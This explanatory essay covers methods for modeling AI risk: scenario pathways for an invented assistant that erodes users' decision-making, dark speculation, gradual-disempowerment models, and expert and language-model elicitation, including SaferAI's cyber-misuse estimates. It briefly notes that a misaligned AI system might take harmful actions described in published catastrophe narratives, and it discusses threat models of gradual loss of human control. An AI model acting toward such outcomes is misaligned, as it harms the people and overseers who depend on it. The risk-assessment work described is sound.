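The invented company measures its outcome directly. It also uses reported reliance, willingness to ask other people and a hand-checked sample of flagged conversations as supporting indicators. It recruits 8,000 volunteers who passed the decision test and gives half of them the assistant for twelve weeks. Everyone then spends four weeks without it and retakes the test. This time, 104 of the assistant's users fail (2.6 per cent), compared with 80 people in the comparison group (2.0 per cent).

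The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.1 to 1.3, so the trial is compatible with both no harm and harm above the company's threshold of one point. Some people in the comparison group probably used a rival chatbot, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The trial also lasted twelve weeks, whereas the threshold applies to a year of use. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the gap in reliance between personal and political conversations was still widening when the month-long experiment ended.

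## Building scenarios that lead from the model to the harm

The results of the invented company's trial fit both a harmless assistant and a harmful one. Before paying for a longer trial, the company needs a step-by-step account of how the assistant could weaken someone's ability to decide. This account is called a scenario, and the chain of causes it follows is called a harm pathway. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats scenarios and estimates as parts of one task. An estimate made without scenarios can miss whole routes to the harm. Scenarios alone, however, give decision-makers little to weigh against the benefits. The paper also warns that a safety case cannot replace this work, because someone writing a safety case is arguing for a conclusion and may never list everything that could go wrong.

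### What the Code requires

The European Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires only that the scenarios for each systemic risk be "appropriate" in number and level of detail. Signatories then build their risk models on these scenarios. When they test an AI model for misuse, they must draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario could.

Writing down a new scenario can also cost a developer money. The Code lets developers skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A model qualifies only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for it and it does no better than the earlier model on the relevant capability benchmarks. A developer that imagines few scenarios therefore meets the first condition more easily than a thorough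 one. The word "reasonably" limits this advantage, but only if a reviewer thinks of the scenario the developer left out.

Manipulation is hard to write scenarios for, since almost any conversation could contain it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories, at its third meeting in March 2026, discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. One proposal was to sort the scenarios by how people are exposed to manipulation. A company might then distinguish between people who talk to the model themselves, people who read its output without knowing its origin, and people whom a third party targets with the model's help.

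Sorting scenarios by how people are exposed to the assistant's output is useful because each route needs different evidence. The invented company has records of its own users' conversations, but they contain nothing about people who read the assistant's words in a forwarded message. Its draft safety case covers only users, and anyone who sorted the scenarios this way would notice that it leaves out these other readers.

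Developers can also correct their scenarios after release. At the taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office explained how data on real use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data could show, for example, that people were using a homework tool to ask for marriage advice.

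### Tracing the steps

The invented company starts by choosing a setting and the people in it. The writers choose users who have recently moved to a new city and live alone, and suppose that this describes 1 million of the 20 million users. They focus on a specific group because an average across all users can hide a small group that suffers most of the harm. One user in the chosen group, a 26-year-old woman, asks the assistant about her landlord, her new job and a man she has started seeing.

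The writers then trace the route from a property of the model to the harm, and note the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends a choice instead of helping her reason | Tests of the model's replies before release | Tests over months of conversation |
| She brings it most of her personal decisions | Usage records, and Kirk and colleagues' finding that reliance was higher in personal conversations | The decisions she makes without it |
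| She stops asking friends and relatives | Survey answers about willingness to ask other people | Whether she had anyone to ask |
| She becomes less able to decide alone | The twelve-week trial | A trial lasting a year |
| The loss persists | The four weeks without the assistant before the final test | A longer follow-up |

The trial provides evidence about the last two steps together, because the volunteers took the final test only after four weeks without the assistant. It reveals little about people who live alone unless enough of them took part. The third step has the weakest support because the company has only people's statements about whom they would ask. Someone new to a city may have nobody to ask.

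Next, the writers change one assumption at a time. If the assistant asked the woman what she was inclined to do before it recommended anything, she might keep practising. If she phoned her sister every Sunday, she might keep asking other people. She might come to rely on the assistant sooner if it remembered a year of conversations.

Changing a step in a scenario can reveal where a safeguard would work. Carpenter and colleagues call a narrative "counterfactual" if it contains a pivotal step at which a different action, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the loss. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for a lethal compound that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. The request is a chance to intervene, because monitoring could detect it and lead security agencies to check laboratories.

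Finally, the writers look for pathways they have missed. So far they have worked forwards from the model, as engineers do in an event tree. Now they work backwards from the harm, as engineers do from a failure in a fault tree, and ask what could have caused it. If the harm is that a person can no longer decide alone, they might think of a husband who never uses the assistant but whose wife brings its answer to every discussion.

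The Code's list of possible risk sources can prompt further scenarios. For example, the list includes interaction with other AI systems, which might suggest a scenario where a letting agency's AI system gives tenants only seconds to answer, so a tenant who lacks an assistant of her own has no time to think. The Code also suggests interviewing lay people and consulting communities. Someone who lives with a heavy user may know of a pathway to harm that engineers would not think of.

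### A pathway for gradual loss of control

Pathways for a whole society are harder to write. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six risks, describing each by a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is humans losing autonomy. Chin fills in the steps using an earlier scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive.

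The pathway shows where safeguards could act. A developer can withhold a model that would help someone make a weapon, but it is unlikely to withhold general capability, because customers pay for it. Chin therefore expects most of the protection to come later in the pathway, from how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs. This is a problem for a safety case because a developer has little control over either.

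The pathway also has gaps. Displacement of labour takes years, so it is not really a single event. Chin says environmental damage builds up continuously and has no single trigger, and the same seems true of labour displacement. The harm also changes along the pathway from lost autonomy to lost income, so the pathway does not cover Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their influence.

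Chin describes the risk as non-linear, with many agents affecting one another. For such risks, the paper recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. The pathway itself, however, runs in one direction, and Chin acknowledges that it represents only one scenario and gives no probabilities.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for adding probabilities, called dark speculation. The idea comes from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sends insurers an invented attack and asks what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. No such attack has ever happened anywhere, but the scenario specifies the wind speed and which neighbourhoods lie downwind.

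For AI, one team would write narratives of this kind, describing the actors, their actions, the setting and the order of events. A separate team of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with others for catastrophes that have happened, publish the result and commission another narrative.

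The mathematics is the insurance formula given earlier, with a yearly rate λ and an average loss *m*. Its full name is a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive independently, so a catastrophe today makes another tomorrow neither more nor less likely. Of Carpenter and colleagues' three classes of events, nobody can estimate the ones not yet imagined, which leaves

expected yearly loss = λ(observed) × *m*(observed) + λ(imagined) × *m*(imagined)

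Underwriters can price an event once it has been placed in the imagined class through a narrative. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe that happens once in 200 years on average and costs €10 billion adds €50 million to the expected yearly loss. The variance of the yearly loss is λ(σ² + *m*²), where λ is the expected number of events per year, *m* is the average cost of one event, and σ is the standard deviation of that cost. Even if the cost is always exactly €10 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about €700 million, 14 times the average. A decision-maker who saw only the average would not know that most years cost nothing and a rare one costs €10 billion.

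An analyst who does not speculate systematically still has some probability π of thinking of the catastrophe, and on average underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λ*m*. If π is 0.2, the shortfall is €40 million. But Carpenter and colleagues measure this shortfall against the speculators' own estimate, so it is only as accurate as the underwriters' figures. They acknowledge that imagined catastrophes provide no reality check. They suggest that the best way to find out whether the method is useless is to try it, but they report no trial of it on AI.

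The two teams work separately so that the writers' fears do not determine the figures. A writer who has spent weeks on a story in which millions die may come to think it likely. Underwriters who did not write it can accept its account of the damage and still give it a rate close to zero. If both teams are anxious, one inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a system, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. The model assumes that the teams are independent, but even teams in separate offices may make the same mistakes if they have read the same alarming books.

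Publishing the narratives is risky because terrorists could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the speculation private, although this would make it harder for teams to learn from one another.

Loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment fit the method poorly because the model separates sudden jumps in loss from slow changes, and Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave the slow changes out. A writer could partly get round this by giving a slow harm a sudden ending. For example, the invented company's writers might imagine that the assistant fails for a week after five years of use, leaving thousands of people unable to decide whether to sign a lease or accept medical treatment. Underwriters could price the losses from that week, but their figure would omit the harm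 done in the previous five years.

### When the steps share a cause

A probability for each step does not determine the probability of the whole scenario. Suppose that each of the five steps in the company's scenario has a probability of 0.5 for a person in the chosen group. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3 per cent

Now suppose loneliness drives every step, so a lonely person goes through all five and anyone else goes through none. If half the group is lonely, each step still has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of the whole chain is now also 0.5.

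The truth probably lies somewhere between. Suppose that each step has a probability of 0.9 for lonely people and 0.1 for everyone else, and that the steps are otherwise independent. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the chance of the whole chain is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 per cent

In a group of 1 million, these three assumptions give about 31,000, 500,000 and 295,000 cases. The company's threshold is 200,000 extra cases, so if the assistant caused all of them, the assumption about dependence would determine whether the harm counted as large-scale. The two higher figures equal 2.5 and 1.5 per cent of all users, which are both above the trial's upper limit of 1.3 percentage points. But the trial is only a partial check, because it lasted just twelve weeks and may have included few lonely volunteers.

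Writers can avoid the error by asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, almost everyone who has gone through three steps is lonely, so the probability of the fourth is close to 0.9. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer whether or not the steps share a cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between steps. Whole catastrophes can also depend on one another. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw, although their model treats events as independent.

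### Vivid stories and incomplete lists

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Psychologists call the error of judging the more detailed scenario more probable the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

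Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave higher estimates for a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The error tends to shrink when people think in frequencies, so the company could ask its experts how many of 100 such users would reach each step.

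Dark speculation is prone to this error because its narratives are deliberately detailed. Carpenter and colleagues assume that a fuller narrative makes the loss estimates more precise. That seems right for Atlanta, where an insurer who knows the wind speed can better judge how far the caesium will spread. The American exercise is mainly about losses. A bomb at exactly that corner at exactly that time has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters who must also give a probability need to know which wider class of attacks the story represents. These classes must not overlap, or the organisers will count some losses twice.

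Writers also tend to base scenarios on past events. Carpenter and colleagues say that writers may favour scenarios resembling ones they already know, and they discuss what Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Chin gives each risk a historical precedent, and for gradual loss of control it is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In less than half an hour, American share prices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion in value, and then recovered. The comparison fits in one way, because markets had spent years adopting automated trading before the crash. But the crash was obvious and soon reversed, while a gradual loss of human influence might be hard to notice and might never reverse. A writer who starts from the Flash Crash could easily miss such a loss.

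A long list of scenarios can also make analysts overconfident. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts who know they have speculated may underestimate what they have not imagined. The company could roughly estimate how many pathways are missing by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 12 pathways and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all pathways, there are about 20 in total. The two teams together found 16, so about 4 are missing.

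Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Teams that have read the same papers will find more of the same pathways, so the estimate of how many are missing will be too low.

### A simulation with borrowed rates

A simulation can follow a scenario for decades, but someone has to supply its rates of change. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that move from one visible crisis to the next and hand more and more decisions to advanced AI. Let *C* be people's capacity to contest the AI's recommendations and *D* the share of decisions delegated to it. Each year,

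*C*(next) = *C* × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 8 per cent and α at 9 per cent a year. With these values, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

Sahoo supports the 8 per cent with figures from other settings, not from any study of governments that delegate decisions to advanced AI. It cites manufacturers that lost 5 to 15 per cent of their operational knowledge per task cycle when they outsourced work, and organisations that lost 10 to 15 per cent of their capability each time someone left an important role. The other cited losses are about 8 per cent a year for the British prison service after privatisation, and 10 to 15 per cent a month in people's accuracy in correcting AI decisions.

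These rates cover different periods, so they are not comparable. A loss of 10 to 15 per cent a month compounds to 72 to 86 per cent a year, but Sahoo treats the evidence on AI oversight as implying a loss of 10 to 15 per cent a year and calls 8 per cent conservative. Some of the references also look wrong. Sahoo cites a paper entitled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month, and an article entitled *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* for losses when people change roles.

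The main problem is that the equation allows capacity to fall or stay level but never to rise, and better rates would not fix this. Sahoo tried other rates, and capacity crossed the threshold after 8 to 12 years with the fastest and 40 to 50 years with the slowest. The paper presents this as evidence that the conclusion is robust, but in this equation continued delegation at any steady rate eventually takes capacity below any threshold. Suppose instead that a government delegates every decision and loses 8 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, but also rebuilds 8 per cent of what it has lost by training and hiring people. If we ignore the loss from disuse, capacity settles at half its original level. The equation assumes that governments would not rebuild in this way, but whether they would is an empirical question.

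Sahoo also tests the idea against the US federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which the paper describes as a drop from 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending. The federal government spent trillions of dollars in both years, so these percentages must refer to a much smaller set of programmes. Even if spending did shift from prevention to crisis response, that would not show how fast people lose their skills when AI makes the decisions.

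### Would people let it happen?

Sahoo's model leaves out recovery. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection to gradual scenarios in general. Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it, and the public stays largely passive while its influence disappears.

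Jedlička argues that history makes this unlikely. People act on what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. They also organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on the use of AI. Displaced professionals may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Countries also regulate AI and protect workers differently, so AI's effects are unlikely to arrive everywhere at the same speed.

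Early political choices can have lasting effects too, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. A gradual scenario could therefore branch, reverse or turn into open conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives.

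Defenders of the gradual scenarios can accept much of this and still expect the harm. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that protests against AI have been too small to stop its spread. Jedlička also says that Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in a gradual scenario that need disappears. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while companies and governments still depended on people's work.

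Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also make the harm worse. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a political bloc that defends further dependence, and people who grow attached to AI systems might help make them socially acceptable. A violent conflict over AI would itself be a serious harm. The critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly and at the same pace everywhere, but Jedlička does not estimate how likely resistance is to prevent it.

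The invented company should therefore add branches in which users resist. The woman in its scenario might grow annoyed with the assistant and stop using it, or her friends might tease her into making a decision herself. But the company cannot count such reactions as safeguards without evidence that they happen often and early enough to prevent the harm. The approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that many people would not notice a reason to resist.

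## Asking experts for probabilities

The invented company has a scenario with five steps, but its trial provides evidence on only the last two. For the first three, it can ask people who study habits, persuasion and advice. If it just invites them to a meeting, the most senior person may decide the answer. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain experts' numerical judgements and combine them, and the nuclear industry has long used it for accidents so rare that past records can't establish their frequency. The resulting numbers are degrees of belief, so a company that includes them in a safety case has to state whose beliefs they are and how it obtained them.

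### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the estimates agree and differ, including the reasons given for outliers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates converge. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor. Three rounds typically take three to four months. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants.

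The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. They first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group without having to agree, then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second set of estimates. Experts answer each question with four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might give a range of 1 to 20 per cent, a best guess of 5 per cent, and 80 per cent confidence in the range. People asked for a range they are 90 per cent sure of usually make it too narrow. Having them choose the range first and then state their confidence reduces this error.

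Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values mark out four intervals. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's intervals should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

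Suppose the counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 for one expert, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 for another. The second expert's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 12. To score this, the analyst compares the actual count *n* in each interval with the expected count *e* by calculating

2 × Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

and uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The first expert scores 0.97 and the second 0.006. An expert's weight is this calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Even with twice the information score, the second expert would get about one-eightieth of the first expert's weight.

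### Evidence that structure helps

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many participants were students answering almanac questions or making short-term forecasts, which is quite different from specialists judging a new technology. Researchers have tested IDEA on geopolitical forecasts and on ecological questions with measurable answers, and the estimates tended to improve after discussion.

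The evidence for Cooke's weighting comes from professional studies in fields such as volcanology and public health. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 of these studies and found that weighted panels usually did better than equally weighted ones, even on test questions held back when setting the weights. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage on held-back questions in 2008, so the benefit is probably real but modest. Weighting may also make little difference to the final estimate. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's protocol to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz report that, for 2050 under strong warming, the weighted median was close to the equally weighted median of 120 millimetres.

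All this evidence comes from questions whose answers someone could check. Structured procedures did better than the alternatives where researchers compared them, which is a reason to use one to estimate the probability of loss of autonomy. But the evidence does not show how accurate that estimate would be.

### SaferAI's method for cyber-attacks

The most developed use of elicitation for AI risk comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it.

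The team began by choosing scenarios. Combining kinds of attacker, target and method gave hundreds of possibilities. The team cut these to nine by dropping near-duplicates, attacks that AI would barely help, and unrealistic scenarios such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

Next, it breaks each scenario into parts:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

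The team breaks the probability of success into a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which partly accounts for causes that the steps share.

The third step is to set a baseline, the value of every factor when attackers get no real help from AI. The team took these values from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, and had a specialist review each model. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This gives some reason to trust his review, but the test covered only one person.

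Fourth, the team uses two benchmarks to indicate how capable an AI system is. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranks the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty.

The fifth step is the elicitation, which follows IDEA. An expert might have to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, and then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware against small firms. With ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them in a second round. Each estimate has four parts, so each expert had to give 400 numbers over the two rounds. Murray and colleagues estimate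 that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' answers into a distribution of yearly damage by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves each expert's overall view, so someone who is pessimistic about every step produces some very high totals. These would mostly disappear if each run mixed answers from different experts.

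In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. An AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. These figures are weaker than they look, because simulated experts, played by a language model, supplied the AI-related estimates for every scenario except the one that the human panel also covered. In two scenarios the estimated damage fell. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* partly attributes this to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. The team calculates an average from a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b* as

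(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

In an invented example, lowest, most likely and highest losses of 0, 1 and 20 million dollars give an estimated average of 4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to 0.5–2 million, the average drops to 1.1 million. The estimated damage falls by almost three-quarters, although nobody has given a reason to think that attacks would do less harm.

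The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

A company could instead ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly, without breaking the question into steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a question up can lose accuracy. An expert who judges a whole attack may allow for routes that the model leaves out, while experts who judge small steps may each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers describe none of them. Errors also compound. If experts overestimate each of five steps by 20 per cent, the product is about 2.5 times the correct value. But when experts give only a total, the company can't tell where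 they disagree. With enough experts, it could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

### What carries over to manipulation

Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for harmful manipulation, because manipulation has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They don't claim it will work for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Their description of manipulation fits a criminal who uses AI to defraud pensioners, but not an assistant that gradually weakens people's judgement while everyone involved means well.

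| Step | AI-assisted fraud | Loss of autonomy through advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminal, victim and method | Ordinary use, with no attacker |
| Decomposition | Attempts, success rate, money lost | A chain of conditional steps for each user |
| Baseline without AI | Reported fraud, which omits victims who never notice | Comparison group in a trial |
| Indicator | Persuasion experiments | Reported reliance, decision tests |
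| Elicitation | Possible, with some outcomes to check against | Possible, with very few |
| Simulation | Possible | Possible, but only as good as the inputs |

The biggest problem is the missing baseline. Experts on ransomware can start from a known rate and estimate how it would change, but experts on autonomy have to estimate both the starting rate and the change. The invented company has a partial substitute, because 2 per cent of its comparison group failed the decision test after twelve weeks. But such a group requires people who use no chatbot, and they will become harder to find. For gradual disempowerment, there is no comparison society.

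The indicator is also weak because SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access) and had to use hacking tasks instead. A benchmark that counted manipulative tactics might not help, because Akbulut and colleagues found that a model could use more of these tactics without changing more people's minds.

Experts will still give numbers when asked. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) asked participants how much persuasion by misaligned AI systems would raise the chance of a bad outcome in several scenarios. The average answer was around 20 to 30 percentage points, but participants disagreed widely within each scenario.

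### Language models as panellists

Since human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing them with language models. They gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and ran them through the Delphi rounds with another copy as mediator. They used two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and three open-weight ones.

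Nobody can observe the true value of most risks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on benchmark scores, which can be checked. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other scores, and asked it to predict the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the two leading models' predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. When they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the panels had been relying on prior information about the agents. Predicting a missing score from similar ones is still much easier than estimating a harm that nobody has measured.

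They then repeated three expert studies with language models in place of the human experts. In one, from SaferAI, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware with AI help. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel on average, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. In the ransomware study, the models matched people well on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts. In the sea-level study, they put the rise by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Matching a human panel would not make an estimate right, since human panels can disagree with each other, as the two malware panels did.

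Simulated experts' misunderstandings can at least be corrected quickly, whereas reconvening a human panel could take months. According to the ransomware briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, although the question was only about the average payment. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median.

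The stated ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The personas also added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 at the end. When five personas on the same model agree, they therefore amount to little more than one opinion. A company that uses such a panel should include several models and report the spread before mediation.

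Errors can also multiply when estimates are combined. In SaferAI's own comparison, simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70 per cent too low, the total would be only 2.7 per cent (0.3³) of the human estimate. The invented company would have a further problem if it simulated experts with the model behind its own assistant, because a model that does not detect when its advice undermines someone's judgement may not detect this in a questionnaire either.

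### Five answers, three averages

The company recruits five human experts instead. It shows them the trial results and asks each for a range for how many percentage points a year's use would add to the share of people who can no longer make decisions alone. Its analysts use each range to work out the probability that the increase exceeds the one-point threshold. The five probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 25 per cent.

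Their mean is 7.5 per cent and their median is 2 per cent. A third method pools the odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five results together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.005 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.333)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0207

This converts back to a probability of about 2 per cent. If the company accepted a probability of up to 5 per cent, whether the assistant passed would depend on which average it used.

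The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert. If that person said 50 per cent instead of 25, the mean would rise to 12.5 per cent, the pooled odds would give 2.5 per cent and the median would not change. Pooled odds are more sensitive than the mean to a confident sceptic. If the lowest answer were 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the pooled estimate would fall to 0.8 per cent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

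The mean makes sense if one of the experts understands the risk correctly and nobody knows which, and SaferAI in effect assumes this by picking experts at random in its simulation. Pooling odds makes more sense when each expert has separate evidence, and variants of it have done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The company should choose its rule before it sees the experts' answers, and publish all five answers whichever rule it uses. Other methods can express ignorance separately from likelihood, which no average can do.

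The reasons behind the answers may matter more than the rule. Someone with no prior opinion would conclude from the trial alone that the twelve-week effect has about a 12 per cent chance of exceeding one point. Three of the experts gave far lower probabilities for a whole year, so they must have other grounds for confidence. Perhaps they think people who have relied on an assistant are out of practice for a few months and then recover. The discussion round should bring out any such belief, because a longer follow-up could test it.

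### Errors that averaging leaves in

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower figures. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Baselines and the invented company's trial result of 0.6 points are also anchors. Hiding the result would deprive the experts of the best evidence available, but the company could ask for estimates before and after showing it.

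Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If *n* experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Five people who have all read the same few studies might have a correlation of 0.6, which makes them worth about 1.5 independent experts. Inviting fifty would raise this only to about 1.6. The company would gain more from one person with different evidence, such as a counsellor who sees heavy users of chatbots.

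The same problem affects an idea from the EU's taskforce of AI developers. According to CADE, the taskforce considered at its March 2026 meeting whether to combine companies' forecasts of when AI will reach more dangerous levels of capability into one industry-wide view. Developers can see unreleased models that outsiders can't, and pooling would stop one company's optimism from determining the figure. But developers use similar methods and benchmarks, and share an interest in forecasts that don't bring stricter rules, so an average would keep any bias they have in common. The forecasts would also be about capabilities, so somebody would still have to estimate the harm. The July meeting dealt with other subjects, according to CADE.

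Whoever picks the panel can also influence the answer, even unintentionally. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. The survey doesn't establish which explanation is right, but in either case a company that recruits only safety specialists, or only engineers, is partly choosing its result. Even a balanced invitation list may not produce a balanced panel if most of those invited don't take part. In SaferAI's study, about four in five did not.

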